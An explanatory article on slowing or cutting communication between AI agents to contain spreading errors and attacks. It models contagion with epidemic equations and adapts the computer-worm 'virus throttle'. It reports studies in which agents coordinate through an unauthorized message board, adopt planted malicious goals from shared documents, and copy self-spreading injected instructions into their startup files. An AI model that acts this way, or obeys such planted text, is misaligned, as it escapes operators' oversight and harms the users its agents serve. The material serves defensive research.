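# Throttling and cutting communication between AI agents to contain spreading misbehavior

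## How misbehavior passes between AI agents, and the tools that act on the channel

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. When an organization runs many agents at once, they exchange messages, files and results, so a mistake or a harmful plan that starts in one agent can spread to others. One way to contain that spread, without changing the models, is to throttle or cut communication between the agents. An operator can slow the traffic, stop it when some measurement looks wrong, divide the agents into groups beforehand, or cut selected links after an alarm. Most of these tools come from network security and software engineering, where people developed them to deal with computer worms and failing servers long before language models could use tools.

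### Agents and their arrangements

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a language model system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, because the loop lets it try something, look at the outcome and change course. The report also counts each running copy as a separate agent. Many copies may share the same model and instructions, but each has its own task and its own context (the text the model is working from).

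In a common arrangement, an orchestrator agent breaks a job into pieces, hands them to worker agents and assembles the results. Coding assistants already do this. The workers generally see only their own piece, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out, so if the orchestrator divides the job badly, the mistake affects every worker and none is well placed to notice it. Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. They may work on a shared problem, or each may have a standing job, such as a personnel agent and a finance agent that have to coordinate when someone is hired. Agents can also be independent copies that run in parallel on separate tasks. AI developers test models this way, and those copies are not meant to communicate.

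How agents are organized affects how far an error spreads. In an orchestrator system, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a wrong search result can stay with one worker if the orchestrator checks the workers' findings against independent evidence, but it spreads to all of them if the orchestrator broadcasts it as a premise. In a hierarchy, a lead agent's inaccurate summary can override correct findings from the agents below it. On a shared board, an unsupported claim spreads each time another agent reads it, unless its origin and status stay attached.

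### Channels, intended and unintended

A channel is any path by which one agent's output reaches another. Channels include direct messages, shared files, shared memory, tool outputs and any service that agents can write to. The indirect ones matter more than a diagram of the system would suggest. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found few that had deliberately connected their agents, apart from coding assistants that start their own workers. Agents working for different employees still came into contact through documents, calendars and codebases.

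In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace, a false claim spread between agents through an empty file. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in the shared file system, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the contents while humans told them repeatedly that there were none. Stored output like this can outlast the exchange that produced it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, list forwarding, summarizing, amplification and storage in shared memory as the ways a local failure becomes system-wide.

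Agents can communicate through some channels that nobody planned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigated such channels after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents with separate tasks coordinated through an unauthorized message board. The researchers examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, starts each agent in its own container, a walled-off software environment, but places all the containers on the same default network. Using only the commands available to an agent, the researchers started a small service in one container and used it to pass three freshly generated markers to another. The transfer failed when they switched off the receiving container's network. The same attempt timed out in another system, Harbor, which gives each session its own network.

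Agents can pass information through shared applications as well as networks. Wu and colleagues note that in the WebArena family of browser tests, two agents with separate browsers can log in to the same application with the same account, so one can read what the other saves there, even if their runs don't overlap in time. In the researchers' transfer test, they gave the receiving container its peer's address and no model took part, so the test shows that the path between the containers is open but not whether an agent would find it.

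### A wrong entry in a calendar

Suppose a company's shared calendar lists a workshop in three meeting rooms at 2 p.m., and a faulty sync changes the time to 4 p.m. That morning, a planner agent reads the calendar and writes a plan to light and signpost all three rooms for 4 p.m. Three worker agents, one per room, read the plan. Each schedules the lamps in its room and posts a notice at the door. When the guests arrive at 2 p.m., all three rooms are dark and the notices show the wrong time.

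The planner had permission to read the calendar and write plans, and each worker had permission to read the plan and control one room. No agent pursued a goal of its own or tried to exceed its permissions, and the workers carried out their instructions correctly. A security system that checked each action against the agent's permissions would have allowed them all, even though the harm spread from one bad entry to three rooms.

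*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured how an error spread through a tree of language-model agents that prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, using real lamps. The researchers corrupted a booking at the moment an agent read it. Across six model deployments, the agent that read the bad entry adopted it in every faulted run, including 80 out of 80 with Qwen 3.8 27B, the model they tested most. When the planner read the bad entry, at least six other agents then worked from the corrupted plan. In the Qwen runs with a corrupted planner and no containment, the agents sent 22 wrong lamp commands and posted 8 wrong announcements after an alert had flagged the fault.

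A booking at the wrong hour looks like any other booking, so that perfect adoption record shows how plausible bad data spreads. It is weak evidence of how readily an agent would adopt a visibly harmful plan.

Errors can also grow as they pass between agents. Reid and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent places rush orders for the materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. Each agent seems to have better grounds for its decision than the one before, because the earlier decisions look like confirmation.

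*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Commonly, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and the belief then led to an action. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often errors die out along the way. The traces do suggest that the agent where a symptom first appears is often a poor guide to where the error began.

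### Contagion and common cause

The calendar workers are a case of contagion, in which an agent misbehaves because it received and acted on another agent's output. Without the planner's bad plan, the workers would have done nothing wrong. Contagion therefore needs both a path that carries the output and a recipient that acts on it, as Wu and colleagues stress. The adoption rate is the probability that an agent exposed to the output acts on it.

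Several agents can also misbehave without influencing one another when they have a common cause, such as a shared model, a shared prompt, a defect in the task or an outside trigger. Reid and colleagues (2025) give the example of five fraud-detection agents built on one base model. Criminals find wording that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that the transactions are sound. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

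The calendar example would be of the other kind if there were no planner and each worker read the calendar itself. The rooms would still be dark at two o'clock, but no agent would have passed the mistake to another. Cutting every link between the workers would not help, because each would keep making the same mistake from the same entry. The operator would have to correct the entry, or pause all the workers until someone had corrected it.

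Cutting a channel can therefore help when misbehavior spreads by contagion, because fewer agents receive the bad output. If the misbehavior has a common cause instead, the cut interrupts useful work and leaves the fault in place. It may even make matters worse if a severed link would have carried a correction from an agent that had noticed the problem.

Agents that communicate through a hidden channel can look identical from the outside to agents that reach the same place without communicating. A hidden channel could explain why many agents turned up on the same message board in the OpenAI incident, but Wu and colleagues list other explanations that fit equally well: the agents' tasks may have contained the same pointer, the agents may have found the board independently, or the information may have been on the public web.

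Running the same model with and without exposure to misbehavior can show whether the misbehavior spread between agents or came from a flaw they share. Wu and colleagues did this in 20 test scenarios. In their four main model set-ups, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of cases on ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95% of cases when they inherited half-finished work that was already heading for that action. A shared flaw would have shown up in the ordinary tasks as well, so most of the harm came from what the agents received. The exposure was strong, though. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe work, inserted it as the agent's own preceding history, and told the agent to continue. A note on a shared board would probably have less effect, and the experiment did not test whether the behavior passed on to a third agent.

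In a live system, the nearest substitute is a provenance record, a log of which agent read which output. If an agent went wrong before it had read anything from an affected agent, contagion didn't cause the error. Often contagion will be only part of the explanation. In 26 of the 95 failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second fault with an independent cause also reached the final failure, so cutting the path of one fault would have left the other in place. Contagion and shared blind spots can also reinforce each other, because agents with the same blind spots are less likely to catch an error that one of them passes along.

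### Four tools and two questions

A **rate limit** caps how many messages an agent may send or calls it may make in a given time. It applies to the sender from the start, so it works before anyone notices a problem. It delays good messages along with bad ones.

A **circuit breaker** acts on a shared tool. It stops calls automatically when a measured condition, such as the tool's error rate, passes a threshold, and later tests whether to resume. Engineers install it in advance and its own measurement serves as the alert; because it shuts the tool for everyone, it can also help with a common cause when the tool is the source of the trouble. (Reid and colleagues use the term more widely, for any automatic halt, including limits on a single agent's activity.)

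In **segmentation**, before any alert, the operator divides the agents into groups that cannot reach one another or can do so only through a controlled gateway. If each floor of the building had its own planner, one planner's misreading would disrupt only its own floor, but a bad entry in a calendar that all the planners read would still disrupt every floor.

**Severing** cuts selected links after an alert. It can leave most of the system untouched, but its success depends on how soon the alert comes and whether operators know where the bad output has already gone. Operators can combine it with quarantine, which pauses the affected agents and blocks their undelivered output.

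Each of these tools should be judged on both how much it slows the spread and what legitimate work it stops, since switching off every agent would stop the spread and all legitimate work with it. In a second smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, an assistant had been working from a corrupted lamp schedule for 15 seconds when the alert came. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 wrong lamp commands still to come, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device command prevented all 13, but it also blocked all 10 commands from a separate automation agent that had never seen the schedule. For that agent, the healthy work retained (the share of unaffected work that still finishes) was zero.

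## How fast a failure spreads, and what a limit changes

An operator who caps messages or cuts a link needs to know how many fewer agents will misbehave. Epidemiologists answer the same question about school closures and travel limits by working out where new cases come from. Their method applies to AI agents with few changes, and Wu and colleagues use it to explain how a rare lapse by one agent could lead many others to misbehave.

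### Where new cases come from

An agent can go wrong on its own or because of another agent, and an affected agent can recover. The number of affected agents therefore changes each hour as follows:

*net new cases per hour = independent failures + (affected agents × exposures per hour × adoption rate × share still unaffected) − recoveries*

In symbols, with N agents of which I are affected:

dI/dt = c(N − I) + k·a·I·(1 − I/N) − r·I

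Here c is the hourly rate at which unaffected agents fail independently, k is the number of exposures each affected agent causes per hour, a is the adoption rate, and r is the hourly recovery rate.

The first term covers the first case in any outbreak and every case that a common cause produces. Even when such failures are very rare per decision, at least one can be likely across many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and a fleet of agents makes 10,000 decisions a day, the chance of at least one failure that day is 63%. This calculation assumes that decisions are independent, but Wu and colleagues point out that a shared prompt or model can make failures cluster. Small tests give only a rough estimate of this term. A model that does no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, the upper 95% confidence bound.

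The second term is contagion. An agent is exposed when it takes in an affected agent's output, even if it doesn't act on that output. The term includes the share of agents still unaffected because exposing an already affected agent adds no new case. That share starts close to 1 and falls as the failure spreads. The last term covers agents that correct themselves and agents that an operator resets.

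A message cap, a closed channel or a severed link changes only k. It does not make agents more skeptical, repair affected agents or prevent independent failures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides contagion into finer factors and pairs each with a defense. For example, isolating agents' messaging lowers the rate of contact, startup files that agents cannot alter make a compromise less likely to last, and revoking an affected agent's credentials gives it less time to do damage. Because the factors multiply, halving the exposures slows early contagion as much as halving the adoption rate.

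### The reproduction number and the doubling time

At the start of an outbreak almost every agent is unaffected, so one affected agent produces about k × a new cases an hour. If agents recover at an hourly rate r, each stays affected for 1/r hours on average. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects:

R = k·a / r

Suppose each affected agent causes six exposures an hour (k), a quarter of the exposed agents adopt the bad output (a), and an affected agent recovers after two hours on average, which is a recovery rate (r) of 0.5 per hour. Each affected agent then causes an average of R = 6 × 0.25 × 2 = 3 new cases. The number of cases grows exponentially at a rate of k·a − r = 1 per hour, so it doubles every ln 2 / 1 ≈ 0.69 hours, or about 42 minutes.

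If the operator cuts the exposures to one an hour, R falls to 0.5 and the spread eventually dies out. One initial case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the first. At R = 0.9 the total is ten. An operator who pushes R just below 1 therefore prevents a runaway outbreak but could still face a damaging incident.

### How much time a cap buys

Now take 1,000 agents, one of them affected, with the same six exposures an hour and the same adoption rate of 0.25, but no recovery. The number of cases doubles every 28 minutes at first. Setting c and r to zero in the equation gives the number affected after t hours:

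I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−k·a·t))

The table compares this with a cap of one exposure an hour. Its last column shows failures from a common cause that makes 2% of the unaffected agents fail each hour, with no contagion and no agents affected at the start.

| Hours | Contagion, 6 exposures an hour | Contagion, 1 exposure an hour | Common cause, with or without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
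| 2 | 20 | 2 | 39 |
| 4 | 288 | 3 | 77 |
| 8 | 994 | 7 | 148 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 288 | 381 |

After four hours, a sixfold cut in exposures has reduced the number of affected agents about a hundredfold, because every case avoided early on would have caused others. But the capped outbreak also reaches 288 agents 20 hours later and, without recovery, eventually reaches every agent. The delay helps only if someone uses it to find and stop the affected agents. The cap also reduces the harm from a slow alarm. Early in the outbreak, each extra hour of detection delay multiplies the number of cases by about 4.5 at six exposures an hour, and by about 1.3 at one.

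These figures are averages, calculated as if any two agents were equally likely to meet. Chance matters a lot while only a few agents are affected, so a real outbreak with the same rates could spread hours earlier or later than the table shows.

The cap doesn't change the common-cause column. For the first two hours, the common cause affects more agents than uncapped contagion does, so an operator who looks only at the number of early cases could easily mistake one for the other. The curves differ in shape, though, because contagion speeds up at first, while the common cause slows as fewer unaffected agents remain.

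If 1,000 agents all start unaffected, 2% of those still unaffected fail independently each hour, and each failure also spreads at six exposures an hour, then 852 agents are affected after four hours. The cap reduces that to 126. A complete cut would still leave 77 affected, because it doesn't prevent independent failures.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), alarming headlines were the common cause of crashes in a simulated stock market. In the standard set-up, agents running on a DeepSeek model chose to sell every time they saw such a headline, and 400 of them crashed the market in every run. Capping the messages between agents would not have stopped the crashes, because the headline reached each agent directly. When the agents' decisions were spread out, with each agent trading on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, although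 600 still crashed it in 97%. A limit on actions can therefore reduce the harm from a common cause when that harm depends on many agents acting at the same moment.

### Exposures are not messages

The quantity k counts agents that take in bad output, which can differ greatly from the number of messages that affected agents send. Suppose an operator caps every agent at one message an hour. If the agents write to one another individually, each message exposes one agent and the cap holds k at 1. If they post to a board that all 1,000 agents read, a single post can expose the other 999. At an adoption rate of 0.25, about 250 of them would act on it before the first agent could post again, even if every agent stayed within the cap.

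A post or file also keeps exposing readers after its author has stopped. A limit meant to control k therefore has to count readers or new recipients (as the virus throttle does) and account for what is already stored.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how a malicious goal spreads between AI assistants through stored documents. The researchers simulated communities of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that had a private memory and could not message the other assistants. Over up to 60 time steps, people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, and other people's assistants later read some of those files. The researchers planted a malicious goal in three documents and tracked which assistants stored it in memory. They tested each of four models in three communities, for 12 runs in all.

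Each assistant affected in the first 15 steps went on to affect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, and 1.66 when the researchers pooled the models. This average, R, later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. The median time between an assistant becoming affected and affecting another was 10 steps, which mostly reflects how often the schedule gave assistants something to do.

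In a larger set of smaller communities, exposure limited the spread more than adoption did. An unaffected assistant that opened a document found the planted goal in it 18 to 55% of the time, depending on the model, and adopted the goal in 69 to 100% of those cases. There is therefore much more room to slow the spread by controlling which documents circulate than by relying on assistants to resist the goal.

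The researchers made conditions favorable to spread, so an R above 1 shows that such outbreaks can happen but is weak evidence of how common they would be. They arranged the large communities so that an outbreak would not die out, and they tuned the attack to each model. They also ran an outside service that restored the planted text whenever an affected assistant sent the service a new document. When they tested the attack without the service, on a different model and in small communities, a single planted document fully affected 21% of assistants. The estimates of R rest on only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and one assistant that affected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

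The average also doesn't show how unevenly the goal spread. Across the 12 runs, 53% of affected assistants didn't affect any others, while the 20% that affected the most others caused 69% of the spread. One document, written at step 5, directly affected 14 readers over the next 41 steps. Directly or through those readers, it accounted for 22 of the 30 cases in its run.

Among assistants affected by step 30, the top 20% caused 62% of the spread, so a cap that reduces every assistant's traffic equally is a poor fit. If an operator could have identified that 20% in advance and held back their documents, the pooled R of 1.66 would have fallen to very roughly 0.6. Identifying them may be feasible, because each of the three biggest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run. The spread was not concentrated in this way for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the four models, and none of its assistants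 affected more than three others.

### Clean-up sets how strict a limit must be

Recovery determines whether a limit ends an outbreak or only delays it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this most clearly by projecting how a self-copying attack might spread among users of OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents.

The researchers first measured the attack on isolated test machines. The attack gets an agent to copy instructions into a configuration file that it loads at every start, and later to pass them to agents it meets. The full cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

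They then projected what would happen among 40,000 agents, assuming that each had five contacts per cycle and that operators cleaned either 5% or 50% of the affected agents each cycle.

The threshold in this model takes only a few steps to derive. Say each affected agent has k contacts in a cycle, with adoption rate a, and operators clean a share g of affected agents per cycle. During the cycle, one affected agent becomes 1 + k·a. After clean-up, (1 + k·a)(1 − g) remain. The spread dies out if that product is below 1, which is the same as saying

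k·a < g / (1 − g)

With five contacts per cycle and an adoption rate of 0.6, k·a is 3. If operators clean 5% of affected agents per cycle, k·a has to fall to about 0.053 to stop the spread, so they would have to cut contacts by a factor of 57, to roughly one every 11 cycles. If they clean 50%, k·a only has to fall to 1, and a threefold cut is enough. In the researchers' own projection, which uses the measured average adoption rate of 0.63 and assumes half of affected agents are cleaned each cycle, the spread dies out at one contact per cycle and persists at two.

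Above the threshold, the model settles at a level where new cases balance clean-up. The share of agents affected at that point is

1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + k·a)

With an adoption rate of 0.6, the long-run shares are:

| Cleaned per cycle | 5 contacts | 2 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% affected | 93% affected |
| 50% | 50% affected | 12% affected |

Cutting contacts from five to two reduces the affected share by three quarters when clean-up is fast, but has almost no effect when clean-up is slow. An operator who can throttle only a little will need to clean up a lot, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high shares in their projection that cleaning more often cannot contain the attack by itself. That holds for the two cleaning rates they modeled, but with an adoption rate of 0.6, the threshold above implies that cleaning more than 75% of affected agents per cycle would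 end the spread even at five contacts. At two contacts, cleaning 55% would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to move more slowly than their projection. Other messages would compete for an agent's attention, and people might notice the odd requests. Their tests also suggest that adoption would not stay constant. When agents had to write out the instructions themselves, the wording drifted and chains averaged three hops out of a possible five. The average was 4.8 when a packaged add-on carried the instructions.

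A contact in the projection is also more than one message, because the measured rates allow up to three attempts per target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. With Kimi-K2.5, the success rate was 22% on the first attempt alone and 40% with up to three. A cap that prevented repeated attempts might therefore reduce adoption per contact as well as the number of contacts, but the researchers did not test one.

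An agent has recovered only if it stops passing the problem on. Restarting did not help in these tests, because the instructions were still in the configuration file after five restarts in all 90 trials. Blocking the harmful commands kept every payload from running, but agents still adopted the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. A monitor that watched only for harmful commands would have counted those agents as healthy. Running the agents' tools in a sandbox, where they could not change the real configuration file, stopped the whole cycle.

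Shared documents also make containment harder, because an assistant whose memory has been wiped can be affected again by the next bad file it opens. In one of the document-sharing runs, a line of spread stalled for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants, because the documents it had produced were still in circulation. The same could happen if an operator lifts a cap after a quiet spell.

### Measured adoption rates

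The adoption rate varies too much between experiments for one value to suit every system. Wu and colleagues tested agents on RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios. The agents did harm in 0–5% of cases when given ordinary tasks and in 40–95% when they inherited unsafe work. When asked directly for the same prohibited action, they complied 10–90% of the time. Every model was more likely to do harm when it inherited the plan than when it was asked directly, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

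If those figures held in a live system, an adoption rate of 0.95 would push R above 1 once each affected agent passed its work to slightly more than one other. At a rate of 0.4, each would have to pass its work to more than 2.5 others. Wu and colleagues caution against estimating R from their results this way because they tested only a single hand-off, with one run per scenario. Their audit of test set-ups found paths between agents but did not measure how often agents use them, so k is also unknown.

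What the agent inherits matters as much as whether it inherits anything. The researchers also cut the unsafe work short at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length. With one model, GLM-5.3-flash, the rate of harm fell from 40% to between 5% and 20%. All six harmful outcomes in the shortened runs came from the 22 cases in which the history still contained a complete, ready-to-execute action. The other 38 cases broke off in the middle of reasoning or text. This part of the experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that a complete action passes misbehavior to the next agent much more effectively than an unfinished plan.

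Adoption also depends on the model and the content. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gave one member of a six-agent coding team an ideology and a drive to spread it by direct message. Benign ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. Teams running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, but teams on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not.

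Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost totally immune. Warnings did much less against the attack in *AgentWorm*, where the most specific instructions the researchers could find in public use lowered its success rate from 65% to 37%. The malicious text ended up in the same trusted file as the warning, and the agents often gave the two equal weight. An operator who relies on a warning to keep adoption low should test it against content that arrives through a trusted source.

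### Spread in different team layouts

The equation assumes that all agents are equally connected, which is true of few real teams. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, replaced that assumption with a map of which agents read which others. In 20 trials per layout, they gave a random codeword to one agent in a team of five and tracked which agents repeated it over five rounds. They then fitted the adoption and recovery rates to the results.

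| Layout | Fitted adoption per link, per round | Fitted recovery per round | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: one hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh: every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

An agent can't doubt a codeword that has no meaning, so the fitted rates describe copying more than agreement. They are still useful for comparing layouts. The mesh has by far the lowest adoption per link but nearly the highest final spread, because each agent hears the codeword from several others and needs to pick it up only once. Removing one link from a mesh would therefore do little to reduce the spread.

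Xie and colleagues predict that an error will grow if the adoption rate multiplied by the spectral radius of the network's connection matrix exceeds the recovery rate. The spectral radius measures how strongly the pattern of links amplifies what passes through it. For five agents, it is 2 in a star and 4 in a full mesh. Multiplying these values by the adoption rate in each network gives 1.34 and 1.48, far above the fitted recovery rates.

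In a one-way chain the number is 0, because nothing an agent sends comes back to it, so the test predicts no growth. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents. A chain adds at most one agent per round, so cases never compound, but four hand-offs are enough to affect everyone in a five-agent chain. A threshold taken from large populations therefore offers little reassurance about a small team.

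How far a failure spreads can depend heavily on which agent it starts with. In a separate test with two star-shaped systems, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source with either the coordinating agent or one of its workers. The notice spread to every agent in both systems when it started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 16% in one system and 10% in the other, because the notice had to pass through the coordinator to reach the other agents.

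## Rate limits and the virus throttle

A rate limit can apply to all of an agent's messages or only to those sent to recipients it has not contacted recently. Researchers developed the second method, called the virus throttle, to slow computer worms.

### The token bucket

The token bucket is a common way to enforce a cap. Each agent has a bucket, which is a counter that starts at a fixed capacity of tokens. Each message uses one token, and tokens return at a steady refill rate until the bucket is full again. When the bucket is empty, the limiter either rejects the next message or holds it until a token comes back.

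Suppose an orchestrator's bucket holds ten tokens and regains one a minute. At 9:00 the orchestrator sends eight assignments in one burst, which leaves two tokens. By 9:05 it has seven. If it now sends eight follow-up messages, seven go out, and the limiter rejects the eighth or holds it until 9:06. If the orchestrator had waited until 9:08, the bucket would have been full and all eight could have gone out together.

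With capacity B and refill rate r, an agent can send at most B + r·t messages in a period of length t. In this example that is 70 in an hour. The refill rate sets the long-run pace, but capacity matters more in a fast outbreak, because an affected agent can send a full bucket of messages at once. If it writes to ten unaffected agents and on average a quarter of them adopt the bad output, it causes 2.5 new cases before the limiter holds back any messages. Keeping R below 1 this way requires both a small bucket and a slow refill, but a small bucket limits the bursts an orchestrator needs to hand out work.

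### How the virus throttle works

The virus throttle eases this conflict by limiting only messages to unfamiliar recipients. Williamson, at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, proposed it in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). An infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one connects less often and tends to return to machines it has just used. The throttle limits how far an infected computer can spread a worm, but it does not keep the worm from getting in.

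Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a version that works as follows:

1. When the computer tries to open a connection, the throttle looks up the destination in a list of up to five recent ones.
2. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes through at once. If it is new but the list has a free place, the connection also goes through, and the destination joins the list.
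3. Otherwise the connection waits in a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, together with any others waiting for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the oldest entry drops off to make room.
5. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

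A healthy computer that makes a few new contacts in a row has to wait a second or two, but its connections still go through. The queue also serves as the alarm. If a worm tries s new machines a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by s − 1 a second and reaches 100 after about 100 / (s − 1) seconds. Williamson and three colleagues published measurements with a harmless test worm in the March 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin, a magazine on computer viruses, and their results are close to that formula:

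| New machines tried per second | Calculated time to alarm | Measured time to alarm | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 106 s | 104 |
| 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| 10 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s | 11 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 |

Faster worms set off the alarm sooner and get fewer connections out. A worm that contacts no more than one new machine a second never makes the queue grow, so it can spread without setting off the alarm.

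### Tests on worms and office traffic

Twycross and Williamson also tested the throttle on two real worms. It stopped Nimda, which attacked web servers, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. It stopped SQLSlammer, which sent 850 packets a second, in 0.02 seconds, before any packets got out.

They then released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines, with ten runs for each level of protection. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in about 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda reached about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all 16 it did not spread. The two published accounts differ on what happened later in the runs with three quarters of the machines throttled. The magazine article reports that every machine was infected within about an hour, while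 the conference paper reports that some were still clean after 70 minutes. In either case, a few unprotected machines could undo much of the benefit, because each could keep scanning for as long as it ran.

The HP team throttled three colleagues' computers for two months to measure how the throttle affected normal work. About 98% of roughly 82,000 connections went through without delay, and the longest delay, which occurred once, was five seconds. The users noticed nothing. The queue never held more than five connections, far below the alarm level of 100.

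Those settings suited web browsing. For email, the team recommended a longer list of about 20 recent addresses and a much slower release of one new address every ten minutes. They also named machines that would be hard to throttle, such as web crawlers, notification services and the servers that look up internet addresses, because these normally contact many different machines quickly.

### Any network layout, on one condition

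*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) makes the general case for throttling. As an alternative, it considers protecting the best-connected computers first, which works well when a few hubs hold a network together. The paper examines four networks that worms and viruses had used. Two of them, the internet's address system and a company's shared administrator accounts, were so densely connected that protecting hubs would achieve nothing. In a university's email address books, the best-connected 10% or so of users would need protection to prevent an epidemic. In a corporate department's email traffic, the figure was 87%.

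A virus writer can also change which network the virus uses, for example by having it collect addresses from old messages instead of the address book. Throttling still works because it limits how fast each machine makes new contacts, whatever the pattern of links between machines. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that if every machine had a throttle, cutting Nimda from 400 new machines a second to one would slow it by a factor of 400, so a day's spread would take more than a year.

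Their argument holds only if normal traffic looks clearly different from epidemic traffic. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, found that the two overlapped more than HP's trial suggests. They ran the throttle's algorithm on recorded traffic from an internet provider. It needlessly delayed 84 of the 404 active machines in the 2003 recording and 59 of the 451 in the 2004 recording, even though they counted only machines whose queues grew longer than five. Web pages probably caused some of these delays, since a single page can load images from ten or more servers.

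The throttle also identified only 5 of 12 infected machines, and it let one slow scanner contact 526 other machines before the alarm went off. Its only false alarms came from five machines running file-sharing programs. These results deserve more weight than HP's on how the throttle affects normal traffic, because they cover hundreds of machines and many kinds of use instead of three office workers.

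Balthrop and colleagues also stressed that throttling slows an epidemic but doesn't end it. HP was planning a commercial version that would let a computer contact at most 50 new networks a minute, and it made the same point. An administrator would still have to remove the virus, according to the Associated Press article *HP Works On Software To Slow Computer Worms* (2004).

The value of the extra time depends on how fast the repair spreads. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* (Shakkottai and Srikant, 2006) modeled a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines. With a fixed number of servers distributing the patch, about 200,000 machines were infected after seven hours, and clearing the worm took about 25 hours. If patched machines passed the patch on, the repair also grew exponentially. When it spread twice as fast as the worm, infections peaked at around 1,000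 and ended within about five hours.

In their model, the peak number of infections is on the order of N^(1/γ), where N is the number of machines and γ (above 1) is the speed of the repair divided by the speed of the worm. With 360,000 machines, throttling the worm to half its speed raises γ from 2 to 4 and lowers the peak from about 600 infections to about 25. These figures are orders of magnitude rather than forecasts, but they show that a throttle helps far more when the repair is already faster than the worm.

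### Limits triggered by failed contacts

When a worm guesses addresses, most of its connection attempts fail. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which only 0.4% of attempts to reach a web server at a random address succeeded. A limiter can therefore restrict machines whose connection attempts keep failing without slowing the others.

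Schechter and colleagues used credits to limit new contacts. Each machine starts with ten. A first contact uses one credit and returns two if it succeeds, and a machine with no credits cannot make new contacts. If a share θ of contacts succeeds, each contact changes the balance by 2θ − 1 on average, so a machine gains credits when more than half of its contacts succeed. Any balance above ten shrinks by up to a third each second, so a worm can't use credits that a busy machine built up earlier. A machine gets one credit after four seconds at zero, so a network outage doesn't lock it out permanently.

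They combined the credits with a statistical test for infection. They assumed that 70% of a healthy machine's first contacts succeed, but only 10% of a scanning worm's. A failure is then three times as likely from a worm (0.9 / 0.3), so the test multiplies the machine's score by 3 after each failure. A success is seven times as likely from a healthy machine (0.7 / 0.1), so the test divides the score by 7 after each success. The score never falls below 1, so a long record of normal behavior before the infection doesn't delay the alarm. The alarm goes off at 19,800, which a machine with a score of 1 reaches after ten failures in a row.

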